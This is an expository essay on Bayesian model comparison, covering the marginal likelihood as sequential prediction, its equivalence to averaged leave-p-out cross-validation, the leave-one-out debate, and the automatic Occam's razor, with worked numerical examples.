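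Dawid shows that a Bayesian forecaster's total log loss is the negative log marginal likelihood. Comparing two models' totals makes sense even if both models are false. By contrast, textbooks interpret a model's posterior probability as the probability that the model is true, given that one of the candidates is, and in most applications none of them is. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, prefers to interpret it as the probability that the model is the most useful candidate, and credits Dawid's analysis with giving "useful" a precise predictive meaning.

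### From past predictions to new data

The modeller wants to know how well a model will predict data outside the training set. Here is the argument that the marginal likelihood helps with this.

1. A model's log marginal likelihood is the sum of its log scores when it predicts each part of the training data from the parts before it. This is a theorem.
2. Nobody used the training data to choose the model's prior or structure, so the predictions were genuine ones. This is a condition on how the modeller worked.
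3. Model A has a higher marginal likelihood than model B, so A was better overall at predicting later parts of the training data from earlier parts. This follows from the theorem and the condition.
4. The training data and the new data come from the same source, and the order of the observations carries no information. This is an assumption about the world.
5. Therefore A, after learning from the whole training set, will predict new data better than B. This is an inductive step, and it does not follow by deduction.

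van der Wilk and colleagues are open about the status of the last step. They write only that it "seems reasonable" that if earlier chunks of the training set accurately predict later ones, the entire training set will predict a test set well. The modulo-19 example shows that no deduction could take us there. After two observations, the lines and the cubics both predict the third with certainty, and both are right. But they predict 0 and 9 respectively at x = 0, so at least one of two equally good records must end in failure.

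The assumption about the source narrows the gap considerably. Observations are exchangeable if every ordering of them has the same probability, as when they are independent draws from one distribution. If the training and test observations are exchangeable together, then yᵢ is as typical of new data as any test point, so its expected score equals the expected score on a test point for a model trained on i − 1 observations. In this sense, each term of the sum is a small test of generalisation. Formal bounds give the inductive step some further support.

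The marginal likelihood is still an imperfect measure of generalisation, for two reasons. Each term scores a single outcome, so a model can do well or badly by luck, particularly in a small dataset. The sum also scores the model after training on 0, 1, …, n − 1 observations, while the modeller will use it after training on all n. Lotfi and colleagues accept that the late terms indicate how well a model generalises, but note that the early terms count just as much and may have little to do with generalisation. For example, a model with losses of 5, 1, 1 and 1 has the same area under its learning curve as one with losses of 2, 2, 2 and 2, but most people would rather use the first model for the fifth prediction.

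The condition that nobody consulted the data is also easy to break. A modeller who sets hyperparameters by maximising the marginal likelihood has used every observation, including the first, to choose the prior that then "predicts" them. This usually makes little difference with one lengthscale and a thousand observations, but Lotfi and colleagues warn that overfitting becomes a real risk when there are many flexible hyperparameters.

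The assumption of a common source fails in many applications. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, distinguishes generalisation within a distribution, where the same process produces the training and test data, from generalisation under distribution shift, where the processes differ. Film tastes change as viewers age, for example, and slang goes out of use. If a model treats its observations as exchangeable, its marginal likelihood is the same for every ordering of the data, so it cannot show that the data have drifted over time. A fixed bias in how people collect data is even harder to notice. Many image datasets place the main subject in the centre of the frame. A model that ignores the corners will predict later photographs in such a dataset well from earlier ones, and the marginal likelihood will rightly favour it, but the same bias could ruin its predictions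 for photographs with the subject near an edge.

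## Is the marginal likelihood a kind of cross-validation?

The log marginal likelihood is exactly equal to a form of cross-validation. In cross-validation, a modeller trains on part of the data, scores the predictions for the rest, and repeats this with other splits. Ordinary cross-validation fixes the size of the training set, whereas the marginal likelihood averages over training sets of every size, from none of the data to all but one observation.

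### Leave-p-out cross-validation

In leave-p-out cross-validation, the modeller holds out p of the n observations, trains on the other n − p and averages the scores of the p predictions. The modeller does this for every possible choice of p observations and averages again. With the log posterior predictive as the score, the result is

S(p) = average over all held-out sets H of size p of (1/p) Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | observations outside H, M)

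where the sum runs over the observations in H. The model predicts each of them separately, so it learns nothing about one held-out observation from another.

Setting p = 1 gives leave-one-out cross-validation, which takes n training runs if done directly. Larger values of p soon require too much computation. With 100 observations and p = 50, there are about 10²⁹ splits. Many modellers therefore use k-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into k blocks and holds out each block once. Setting p = n leaves no training data, so the model predicts every observation from its prior.

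### The equivalence

Fong and Holmes proved that

log p(y | M) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n)

The proof adds up the entries of a table in two ways. The table has a row for each of the n! orderings of the data and a column for each position. In each row, the entry in column i is the log probability the model gives to the i-th observation in that ordering, after learning from the i − 1 before it. By the product rule, every row total equals the log marginal likelihood, so the average row total does too.

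We can also compute that average column by column. The prediction in column i depends on which observations came earlier, but not on their order. Each combination of i − 1 earlier observations and one next observation appears in the same number of rows, (i − 1)! × (n − i)!. The column average is therefore the average score over all training sets of size i − 1 and all observations outside them, which is S(n − i + 1). Adding the column averages gives the theorem.

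In the two-point example, the symmetric model's leave-one-out scores are −0.091 for y₂ given y₁ and −0.178 for y₁ given y₂. With no training data, its scores are −1.421 for y₁ and −1.335 for y₂.

| Model | S(1) | S(2) | Sum = log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | −0.134 | −1.378 | −1.512 |
| Unconstrained | −1.378 | −1.378 | −2.756 |
| Antisymmetric | −8.706 | −1.378 | −10.084 |

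A dataset of n observations has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets that could be held out, which is three for n = 2 and more than 10³⁰ for n = 100. The marginal likelihood covers all of them with a single integral over the prior.

Mattei states the result for models that treat the data as exchangeable, and credits Gneiting and Raftery with a related refinement in 2007. In a time series the sum would still be correct, but many of its terms would measure how well the model predicts earlier observations from later ones, which few forecasters would accept as a test.

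### Why the score has to be logarithmic

The proof requires every row of the table to have the same total. Fong and Holmes's uniqueness theorem shows that only the log posterior predictive guarantees this.

Their setting is more general than Bayes' rule. Let l(w, y) be a non-negative loss for predicting y with parameters w, and let losses add across observations. The modeller learns by multiplying the prior by exp(−c × l), where c is a positive constant, and renormalising. This is Bayes' rule when l is the negative log likelihood and c = 1. To score a prediction, the modeller applies a function g to the loss, averages g(l) over the current distribution of w and takes the logarithm.

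The theorem requires g to be continuous and decreasing, and the running total to equal the score for the whole dataset taken at once, for every prior, every set of parameters and every n. The only useful g is then exp(−c × l). Under Bayes' rule, this makes each score the log posterior predictive and the total the log marginal likelihood, whether or not the model is true.

A case with two observations and two parameter values shows why. If the prior is certain of one parameter value, there is nothing to learn, and the second condition reduces to g(a)g(b) = g(a + b) for any losses a and b. So g must be an exponential, g(l) = exp(−λl). If the prior is uncertain, the condition then holds only for λ = 0 or λ = c. Since λ = 0 gives every prediction the same score, the modeller must use λ = c, which weights losses in scoring exactly as in learning.

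The theorem applies only to running totals, so it is not an argument against leave-one-out, whose total doesn't depend on order either because it always trains on all the other observations. Even for running totals, we could remove the effect of order from another score, such as squared error, by averaging over all orders. This averaging is unnecessary with the log score, which is why one integral can replace so many splits.

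### What "without cross-validation" means

Since the two quantities are equal, choosing a model by marginal likelihood "without cross-validation" can only mean skipping the cross-validation procedure. The modeller does not set any data aside, so the final model can be trained on all of it. The modeller also evaluates the integral once for each candidate instead of training it repeatedly.

The marginal likelihood is also often differentiable with respect to the hyperparameters, which matters most when there are many of them. Ten hyperparameters with five candidate values each make almost ten million combinations, and ten-fold cross-validation would need ten training runs for each combination. With gradients, a modeller can adjust all ten hyperparameters at once.

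In the two-point example, let ρ be the prior covariance between f(−1) and f(+1). It is −1 for the antisymmetric model, 0 for the unconstrained model and 1 for the symmetric model. At ρ = 0, the log marginal likelihood rises at a rate of y₁y₂ / 1.1² = 0.74 nats per unit of ρ, and it keeps rising until ρ = 1. Gradient ascent from the unconstrained model therefore reaches the symmetric model. The maximum log likelihood is 0.465 for every ρ strictly between −1 and 1, so its gradient with respect to ρ is zero over that range.

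These advantages are smaller against a well-implemented leave-one-out score. In this example, that score is also an explicit function of ρ and has a gradient too. Nor does leave-one-out always require retraining. When the noise is independent, Bayes' rule gives

1 / p(yᵢ | all other observations, M) = ∫ [1 / p(yᵢ | w, M)] p(w | y, M) dw

so a modeller can estimate all n leave-one-out predictions from one set of samples from the full posterior. A few samples can dominate the average when yᵢ has a strong influence on the posterior. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015), therefore stabilise the weights. They warn that leave-one-out can still fail with weak priors and sparse data.

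The integral behind the marginal likelihood is often the harder one to compute. One method in *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a Python library for Bayesian inference with neural networks, rearranges Bayes' rule:

log p(y | M) = log p(y | w, M) + log p(w | M) − log p(w | y, M)

This holds for any w with positive posterior density, but the library learns that density from simulations, so errors in the learned density carry over to the result. The library estimates expected predictive performance separately, by cross-validation.

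### How leave-one-out differs

Leave-one-out is S(1), one of the n terms in the sum. It measures how well a model predicts after training on nearly all the data, whereas the marginal likelihood gives equal weight to every training-set size, including very small ones. *Bayesian Model Selection* (Kirsch, 2023) describes leave-one-out as the last conditional term of the marginal likelihood. Per observation, the two measures converge as the data grow, but they can rank models in opposite orders when data are limited, and Kirsch adds that "limited" can still mean a lot of data.

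*Cross-Validation vs Bayesian Model Comparison*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with simulated rolls of a 100-sided die. One model assumes that the die is fair, and the other learns the frequency of each face. Both criteria favoured the learning model when the die was biased. When it was fair, the Bayesian evidence for the fair model kept growing over 10,000 rolls, while the cross-validation difference stayed roughly flat. By then the learning model had found the right frequencies, so the two models made almost the same predictions, and cross-validation does not account for how many rolls the learning took.

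### The dispute over leave-one-out

Leave-one-out cross-validation can keep choosing a model that is larger than necessary. Jun Shao proved in *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation* (1993) that, for linear models, its probability of selecting the model that predicts best does not approach one as the data grow. This happens when two candidate models are both correct but one has unnecessary parameters. The remedy is to hold out a fraction of the data that approaches one as the dataset grows.

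Suppose the data are n draws of Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. One model fixes the mean at 0, and the other learns it from a standard Gaussian prior. In large samples, leave-one-out chooses the second model whenever n times the squared sample mean exceeds 2, which happens by chance in 16% of datasets, however large n is. The marginal likelihood wrongly chooses the second model in about 3% of datasets with 100 observations and 0.24% of those with 10,000. But the mistake also does less harm as n grows. At the leave-one-out threshold with 10,000 observations, choosing the second model worsens new predictions by about 0.0001 nats each on average.

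*Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* (Gronau and Wagenmakers, 2018) illustrates the problem with a general law, such as "all swans are white". One model gives every swan a probability of 1 of being white. The other treats the proportion of white swans as unknown, with a uniform prior on it. After observing k swans, all white, this second model gives the next swan a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2) of being white.

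Suppose all n observed swans are white. The flexible model's marginal likelihood is ½ × ⅔ × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1), so the Bayes factor for the law is n + 1. Leave-one-out uses only the last factor, n/(n + 1), repeated n times. The corresponding ratio, which Gronau and Wagenmakers call a pseudo-Bayes factor, is (1 + 1/n)ⁿ, and it never exceeds e ≈ 2.718.

| White swans observed | Bayes factor for the law | Leave-one-out ratio for the law |
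|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 11 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 101 | 2.70 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 2.72 |

As a weight between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.731. They found the same limit in two other examples, tests of whether a success rate is exactly one half and whether a Gaussian mean is exactly zero. With some priors, the support even falls as favourable evidence accumulates. If the flexible model's prior is Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight near 0 and 1, the leave-one-out ratio for the law falls from 2 after one white swan towards 1.65 as more are seen.

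In reply, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, objected to how Gronau and Wagenmakers had used the method. They argued that a leave-one-out score is an estimate with sampling error, which must be accounted for when turning the score into a weight. They also argued that a true model is almost never among the candidates in practice, and that leave-one-out is meant for that situation. Their third argument was that when a flexible model contains a simpler one that is true, the two end up making the same predictions, so it hardly matters which one is used. In an earlier blog post, *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, Vehtari was surprised that the weights were as high as 0.731, because he had expected something nearer one half.

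Vehtari and colleagues prefer stacking, which chooses the mixture of models whose leave-one-out predictions have the highest log score. In the swan example, stacking gives the law a weight of 1 for any number of white swans. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Rejoinder*, questioned whether two white swans warrant that weight. They also treated three ranges of a success rate as separate models: below 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.75, and above 0.75. After ten successes in twenty trials, the middle range had a posterior probability of 0.99, but stacking gave it a weight of zero because an equal mixture of the two outer models predicted slightly better, giving each outcome a probability of 0.498 instead of 0.479. Stacking weights can therefore produce good predictions without showing which model is plausible.

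Gronau and Wagenmakers also rejected the claim that Bayes factors require a true model, and complained that leave-one-out uses the future to predict the past. That complaint is weaker than it looks because, by Fong and Holmes's theorem, the marginal likelihood includes the same backward predictions in its average. But unlike the leave-one-out score, the marginal likelihood also equals the score of a purely forward sequence of predictions.

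Much of the disagreement comes from different goals. A psychologist testing whether an effect is exactly zero wants evidence that accumulates, and the marginal likelihood provides it. Someone who only wants good predictions will do almost as well if leave-one-out picks a larger model whose estimates are already close to the right values. Shao (1997), in *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection*, similarly sorted selection methods into three classes by their behaviour in large samples. One class is valid when a correct model of fixed size exists.

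For inductive biases, the important question is whether the flexible model would eventually learn the constraint from data. It never does in the two-point example extended to m independent mirrored pairs, because no pair carries information about another. If the function is truly symmetric, the symmetric model's total leave-one-out advantage grows by about 1.75 nats per pair, compared with 0.88 for the log marginal likelihood. The leave-one-out figure is twice as large because it counts the information shared within each pair twice, once when predicting each point from the other. Leave-one-out can therefore detect a useful symmetry while the data are sparse, and its support for the symmetric model levels off only once the flexible model has enough data to match it.

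Hyperparameters are harder to choose with leave-one-out cross-validation, because a continuous one, such as a lengthscale, gives an unlimited number of nearly identical models. Vehtari and colleagues concede that cross-validation is too variable to separate models that perform similarly, and that this gets worse as the number of similar models grows. They call it "the price we pay for not trusting any model". The marginal likelihood avoids some of this variability by relying on the model's own assumptions, which is a disadvantage when those assumptions are badly wrong.

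*Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics* compares criteria for choosing models of evolution and concludes that Bayes factors are inadequate for selecting the model that best approximates the truth. It recommends leave-one-out cross-validation instead, and describes Bayesian model selection as an open problem, with no general agreement on the guiding principles. Researchers are still studying how reliable leave-one-out is. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2025) examine the uncertainty of leave-one-out comparisons, and *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* (2026) covers diagnostics for the computation.

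## Where does the penalty on complexity come from?

In the two-point example, the unconstrained model can fit the data better than the symmetric model, yet its marginal likelihood is lower. This penalty for extra freedom arises without anyone adding it, and statisticians call it the automatic Occam's razor, after the principle of accepting the simplest explanation that fits the data. We can derive the same penalty from the fact that probabilities sum to one, from the shrinking of the posterior, from a determinant in the Gaussian process formula, or from the losses a model incurs while it is still learning.

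### A fixed amount of probability

The probabilities a model assigns to all possible datasets sum to one (for continuous data, the density integrates to one). A model that allows many datasets must therefore give each one less probability on average. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, illustrates this with a figure whose horizontal axis represents every possible dataset. A simple model appears as a tall, narrow curve and a flexible model as a low, wide one, each with an area of one under it. The simple model has the higher marginal likelihood if the observed dataset lies under the tall part of its curve, and the flexible model does if the dataset lies well outside that curve.

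Unlike marginal likelihoods, a model's maximum likelihoods can add up to more than 1 across all possible datasets. In the modulo-19 example with three observations, the set of all functions reaches a maximum likelihood of 1 on all 6,859 possible datasets, so its total is 6,859. The straight lines reach 1 on only 361 datasets, so their total is 361. Dividing a maximum likelihood of 1 by each total gives the two marginal likelihoods, 1/6859 and 1/361.

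MacKay works through a similar case with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One theory is that each number adds a fixed integer to the last. If the integer and the starting number are each equally likely to be any integer from −50 to 50, only one pair of values gives this sequence, so its probability is 1/101², or about 0.0001. Another theory is that each number is cx³ + dx² + e, where x is the number before it and c, d and e are fractions. This also fits perfectly, with c = −1/11, d = 9/11 and e = 23/11, and predicts −19.9 as the next number. With numerators from −50 to 50 and denominators from 1 to 50, the probability of the sequence under this theory is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The Bayes factor is therefore about forty million in favour of the first theory, without including any prior preference for arithmetic progressions.

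Lotfi and colleagues compare a straight line, w₁x, with a polynomial of degree 100, w₁x + w₂x² + … + w₁₀₀x¹⁰⁰, where every weight has a standard Gaussian prior. Every power of x equals 1 at x = 1, so a single observation there with noise variance 0.1 has a prior variance of 1.1 under the line and 100.1 under the polynomial. If we observe y = 0.5, its density is about 8.5 times higher under the line. If we observe y = 5, its density is about 8,000 times higher under the polynomial. The two densities are equal at y = ±2.24, so the marginal likelihood favours the line when y falls between those values and the polynomial when it falls outside them.

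### The Occam factor

Suppose a model has one parameter w, with a uniform prior over a range of width σ_w, and the data narrow it to a single peak of width σ_w|y around its best value ŵ. MacKay approximates the integral for the marginal likelihood by the height of the peak times its width:

p(y | M) ≈ p(y | ŵ, M) × σ_w|y / σ_w

The Occam factor is the ratio of a parameter's posterior width to its prior width. If w could have been anywhere in a range of width 10 and the data narrow that range to a width of 0.1, the factor is 0.01, which lowers the log marginal likelihood by 4.6 nats. We can think of the model as a hundred submodels, only one of which is consistent with the data. A parameter that needs fine tuning lowers the marginal likelihood more than one that fits with a rough value.

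In MacKay's main example, a picture shows a tree with what looks like one box behind it. There could instead be two boxes, with the trunk hiding the place where they meet, but they would need to match in height and colour. MacKay assumes about 20 distinguishable heights and 16 colours. Each box must also have an edge hidden behind the tree, which he gives a probability of about one half. Together, these coincidences give odds of 20 × 16 × 2 × 2 = 1,280, or roughly 1,000 to 1, in favour of a single box. The Occam factors here are the probabilities of the coincidences that the two-box theory requires.

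There is also an exact version, which does not assume a single peak. Bayes' rule, rearranged as in the previous section, makes log p(y | M) equal to log p(y | w, M) − log [p(w | y, M) / p(w | M)] for every w, so we can average the right side over the posterior:

log p(y | M) = E[log p(y | w, M)] − KL(posterior, prior)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior density, averaged over the posterior. It is zero if the data leave the distribution unchanged and grows as the posterior moves away from the prior or narrows. *Bayesian evidence for the tensor-to-scalar ratio r and neutrino masses mν* (2021), a cosmology paper, identifies this divergence as the Occam penalty.

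In the two-point example the parts are as follows.

| Model | Expected log likelihood | KL divergence | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | −0.057 | 1.455 | −1.512 |
| Unconstrained | −0.519 | 2.237 | −2.756 |
| Antisymmetric | −9.037 | 1.047 | −10.084 |

The symmetric model does better than the unconstrained one on both counts. Its best function fits slightly worse, but its posterior functions fit better on average, because both observations inform its single free value, while the unconstrained model has to learn two values from one observation each. *Non-Gaussian Likelihoods for Type Ia Supernovae Cosmology* (2023) gives the rule of thumb that the average log likelihood is half a nat below the maximum for each parameter. Here the gap is 0.497 nats for the symmetric model, which has one parameter, and 0.984 nats for the unconstrained model, which has two.

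The antisymmetric model has the smallest divergence of the three and by far the worst total. The observations pull its free value in opposite directions, so its posterior mean stays near zero. A small penalty therefore means only that the posterior stayed close to the prior, and how well the model fits the data is measured by the expected log likelihood.

The data supplied 2.1 bits of information about the symmetric model's one parameter and 3.2 bits about the unconstrained model's two. Learning more counts against a model because a model that needs more information from the data to settle its parameters has less of the data left to predict.

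The line between fit and penalty is partly conventional. Rougier and Priebe (2019), in *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection*, evaluate the same identity at a single point, the peak of the posterior, and call the resulting penalty "flexibility". It is 1.932 for the symmetric model and 3.146 for the unconstrained one. The fit terms also change, so the totals stay the same. Fowlie gives the general rule, which allows averaging over any distribution of the parameters.

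Rougier and Priebe argue from this that a statistician who penalises the fit by anything other than flexibility is in effect maximising the marginal likelihood with an extra penalty. The statistician should then be able to say which defect of the marginal likelihood the extra penalty corrects. They call this a weak justification, because in particular applications the statistician may well have a good answer.

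### The log-determinant of a Gaussian process

For a Gaussian process, the log marginal likelihood has two terms that depend on the kernel, −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and −½ log |K + σ²I|. Textbooks call the first the data fit and the second the complexity penalty. Lecture slides from Columbia University present the determinant as a volume. In the two-point example, the smallest region that contains 95% of a model's probability is an ellipse in the plane of y₁ and y₂. Its area is 8.6 for the symmetric and antisymmetric models, whose covariance matrices both have determinant 0.21, and 20.7 for the unconstrained model, whose covariance matrix has determinant 1.21. This is the normalisation argument with an area in place of the width of MacKay's curve.

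The determinant also contains the ratio of posterior to prior width. For a model that is linear in Gaussian weights, the formulas in Rougier and Priebe lead to

½ log |K + σ²I| = log (prior volume / posterior volume) + n log σ

where the volume of a Gaussian is the square root of the determinant of its covariance matrix, or the standard deviation if there is only one parameter. The last term is the same for all models with the same noise. The symmetric model's one free value starts with a standard deviation of 1 and ends with 0.218. The unconstrained model's two values each end with 0.302, so their joint volume shrinks to 0.091. The logarithms of these ratios differ by 0.876, exactly the difference between the two log-determinant terms.

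The determinant is the product of the variances of the one-step predictions. For the symmetric model, these variances were 1.1 for y₁ and 0.191 for y₂, so the determinant is 0.21. For the unconstrained model, both were 1.1, so the determinant is 1.21. The log-determinant therefore adds up how wide the model's predictions were at each step. If the function really is symmetric, the data-fit terms of the two models are equal on average, so the symmetric model's average advantage of 0.88 nats per mirrored pair comes entirely from its narrower predictions.

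The same two terms determine the choice of lengthscale. Suppose we observe the values −1, 0 and 1 at x = 0, 1 and 2, with noise variance 0.1, and use the squared-exponential kernel with prior variance 1. The total below includes the constant −2.757, and all figures are rounded.

| Lengthscale ℓ | Data fit | Minus half the log-determinant | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.909 | −0.143 | −3.809 |
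| 0.7 | −0.923 | −0.024 | −3.704 |
| 1.25 | −1.217 | 0.485 | −3.488 |
| 3 | −3.342 | 1.203 | −4.895 |
| 10 | −8.347 | 1.650 | −9.454 |

A longer lengthscale makes neighbouring values more alike under the prior, which shrinks the volume of likely datasets. It also makes a rise from −1 to 1 over two units harder to explain. The best compromise is near ℓ = 1.25. Slides by Williams, in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, plot the same two opposing curves, and Cai (2026), in *Sparsity by Default*, writes the gradient for any hyperparameter θ as

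½ tr[(ααᵀ − (K + σ²I)⁻¹) ∂(K + σ²I)/∂θ], with α = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y

The term with ααᵀ comes from the data fit, and the term with (K + σ²I)⁻¹ comes from the determinant. If the data came from the model, ααᵀ would equal (K + σ²I)⁻¹ on average. The gradient is therefore zero when the kind of variation that θ controls is about as large in the data as the model predicts.

The name "data fit" is slightly misleading, because the term also measures how far the fitted function lies from the prior mean. In the two-point example, errors at the observations account for only 0.045 of the symmetric model's 0.455 nats. The "complexity" term also includes noise. According to the Columbia University slides, a larger noise variance raises the penalty, just as a shorter lengthscale does. Noise is penalized because a model in which everything is noise allows almost any dataset.

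### The cost of predicting before one has learned

The product rule gives the penalty a more familiar meaning. Suppose the data are draws from a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and the prior on the mean is very wide. After i − 1 observations, the model predicts the next one with a mean equal to their average and a variance of 1 + 1/(i − 1). Compared with a forecaster who knows the true mean, its expected extra loss on observation i is

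½ log (i / (i − 1)) ≈ 1/(2i)

The extra loss is 0.347 nats on the second observation, 0.053 on the tenth and 0.005 on the hundredth. The extra losses from the second observation to the n-th add up to exactly ½ log n. The loss on the first observation depends on the width of the prior.

Other models behave similarly if they are regular, which means roughly that the data determine every parameter and the posterior becomes Gaussian around a single point inside the allowed range. After i observations, each parameter's squared error is proportional to 1/i, and the extra loss is proportional to the squared error. In suitable units each parameter contributes 1/(2i), so d parameters cost about d/(2i) at step i. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n grows like log n, the total is about (d/2) log n. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, subtracts this amount from the maximum log likelihood:

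log p(y | M) ≈ log p(y | ŵ, M) − (d/2) log n

*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* derives the same expression for sequential prediction, as the extra loss compared with the best parameters chosen in hindsight. The expression also follows from the ratio of the prior's width to the posterior's. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) notes that this ratio grows like √n for each parameter, so each contributes ½ log n. *Predictability, complexity and learning* derives it from the amount of information past data carry about future data.

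The penalty is the total extra loss from predicting while the parameters are still uncertain. With 10,000 observations, the penalty is 4.6 nats per parameter, and half of that comes from the first 100 observations.

Fowlie traces the penalty using two laws for the height of an object falling under gravity. One is quadratic in time, with two unknown coefficients, and the other adds a cubic term with a third. Fowlie scores both laws on four measurements in turn. The quadratic law predicts them better by factors of about 1.2, 2.9, 18 and 2, which multiply to a Bayes factor of about 120. The factor of 18 comes at the third measurement because the first two measurements are enough to determine the quadratic law but not the cubic.

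The formula (d/2) log n only approximates the penalty in the marginal likelihood, and it can be inaccurate. In the swan example, the flexible model has one parameter, the proportion of white swans. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) gives the penalty for such a parameter as ½ log n plus a bounded term. With a uniform prior and 50 white swans out of 100, the exact penalty (the log likelihood of the best fit minus the log marginal likelihood) is 2.08 nats, close to ½ log 100 = 2.30. With 100 white swans out of 100, it is 4.62 nats, because the best-fitting proportion is at the edge of its range, where the posterior's width shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

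The bounded term also matters. For the unknown Gaussian mean with prior variance v, half the log-determinant is ½ log(1 + nv). With 100 observations, it is 2.31 for v = 1 and 6.91 for v = 10,000, while the BIC penalty is 2.30 in both cases. A vague prior can therefore produce a misleadingly large penalty. Rougier and Priebe advise against replacing flexibility with the BIC penalty because log n grows so slowly that the bounded terms may determine the result of the comparison at any realistic n. Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, add that deep networks are not regular. Their likelihoods have flat directions, along which the parameters can change without affecting the fit, so the number of parameters overstates the penalty.

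### Why the penalty is not a count of parameters

Outside regular models with comparable priors, we can infer little about the penalty from the number of parameters. Suppose the earlier polynomial of degree 100 keeps its hundred parameters, but the prior standard deviation of the weights halves with each power of x, starting from 1. The prior variance of an observation at x = 1 then falls from 100.1 to 1.43. If we observe y = 0 there, the polynomial's log density is 0.13 nats below the straight line's, compared with 2.26 nats before.

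Similarly, *Bayesian evidence for the tensor-to-scalar ratio r and neutrino masses mν* observes that a parameter adds no penalty if the data do not inform it. Its posterior equals its prior, so it adds nothing to the KL divergence. This is why the four unmeasured objects that ruined MacKay's other estimator had no effect on the marginal likelihood.

Rasmussen and Ghahramani (2001), in *Occam's Razor*, tested the idea with sums of sine and cosine waves. A model of order D includes frequencies up to D and has 2D + 1 weights. They compared orders 0 to 11 on 24 noisy observations of a step function. When every frequency had the same prior variance, the marginal likelihood peaked around order 6 and fell on either side. When the prior variance fell with the cube of the frequency, the marginal likelihood rose until the model was large enough and then stayed flat, and the predictions hardly changed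 beyond that point.

They then fixed the order at 200, which gives 401 weights, and varied the exponent that sets how quickly the prior variance falls with frequency. A faster fall gives a prior over smoother functions. The marginal likelihood peaked at an exponent of about 3, on the border between rough and smooth. It still penalized complexity in the largest model, but the penalty depended on the complexity of the functions rather than the number of weights.

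This resolves an apparent disagreement among Bayesians about whether to select a model's size or make it large. *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011) reproduces a message in which MacKay agrees with the statistician Andrew Gelman that people should use "models the size of a house", as long as they believe in them. He argued that honest Bayesian modelling applies Occam's razor anyway, without a bias towards small models.

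A model with no parameters can be the most complex one in a comparison. Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, computed MacKay's figure for a problem small enough to enumerate. Each dataset labels the nine points of a 3 × 3 grid with +1 or −1, so there are 512 datasets. Three of their models draw a more or less sharp straight boundary between the two labels, using one, two or three weights. The fourth has no parameters and assigns every dataset a probability of 1/512. It spreads its probability the most widely, and has the highest marginal likelihood only on datasets that no straight boundary describes well. Another parameter-free model could instead concentrate its probability on eight chosen datasets, assigning 1/8 to each.

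Their computed figure also differs from MacKay's sketch, which orders datasets from simple to complex along one axis. The two datasets most probable under the three-weight model were among the least probable under the one- and two-weight models. They found no single ordering of datasets or models by complexity, and noted that Bayes' rule does not require one.

### Is simplicity always relative?

This raises the objection that if the penalty depends on the prior, so does which model counts as simple, and Occam's razor seems only to reflect the modeller's assumptions. Fortuin (2026), in *Occam’s Razor in Bayesian Inference*, argues that there is no practical, universal definition of simplicity. Bayesian inference measures it relative to a prior, data compression relative to a code, and some generalisation bounds relative to a reference distribution. Even the length of the shortest computer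 program that produces a hypothesis varies with the programming language, though by at most an additive constant, and nobody can compute it in general.

The objection applies to the modulo-19 example. If we record each output as z = y − x³ + 4x² instead of y, the contrived cubics become straight lines and the original straight lines become cubics. Each class still gives the three observations a probability of 1/361, because every dataset in y corresponds to exactly one dataset in z. It is an advantage of the marginal likelihood that it doesn't depend on the description, but this also means we cannot use it to show that the lines were the simpler class.

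The choice of prior raises the same difficulty. Suppose a parameter lies between 0.001 and 1, and the likelihood is concentrated near 0.01. A prior that is uniform in the parameter has a density of about 1 there, while a prior that is uniform in its logarithm has a density of about 14.5. Neither prior is clearly more neutral, yet the Bayes factor between the two models is about 14, even though they have the same likelihood and parameter range.

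MacKay concedes that the numbers depend on such assumptions but holds that the qualitative effect does not. Fowlie's falling object is a counterexample. The Bayes factor of 120 assumed a prior standard deviation of 50 m/s³ for the cubic coefficient, which might suit a sheet of paper fluttering to the ground. If the cubic term instead stands for a slow drift in the strength of gravity, the prior should allow only tiny values. The Bayes factor is then close to 1, and the law with the extra parameter is hardly penalized, because it makes almost the same predictions as the law without it.

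The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that probability theory proves simple theories more likely to be true. It is much weaker against using the marginal likelihood to choose inductive biases, because the sequential argument does not rely on simplicity. A prior has a high marginal likelihood if it predicts the data well from the start, whether or not people would call it simple. The modeller supplies the list of candidates and can still use the data to rank them.

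On this reading, Fortuin seems to go too far in concluding that no common measure of complexity exists for models of different classes, such as neural networks and Gaussian processes. Fortuin is right about the penalties taken alone, since each is relative to its own model's prior. But both models assign a probability to the same observations, and those probabilities can be compared. MacKay accordingly treats the marginal likelihood as a way to compare parametric models with non-parametric ones.

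*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) questions whether we need to choose a single hypothesis at all. It calls the word "simplicity" vague and its relevance to science obscure, and asks whether choosing by such a criterion leads to good decisions. It proposes reporting predictions under all the hypotheses that the evidence allows. A Bayesian can partly agree, because the ideal Bayesian prediction averages over all the models, weighted by their posterior probabilities. But those weights still depend on the priors. When the data cannot separate two hypotheses, as with the lines and the cubics after three observations, an average also hides a disagreement that a range of predictions would show.

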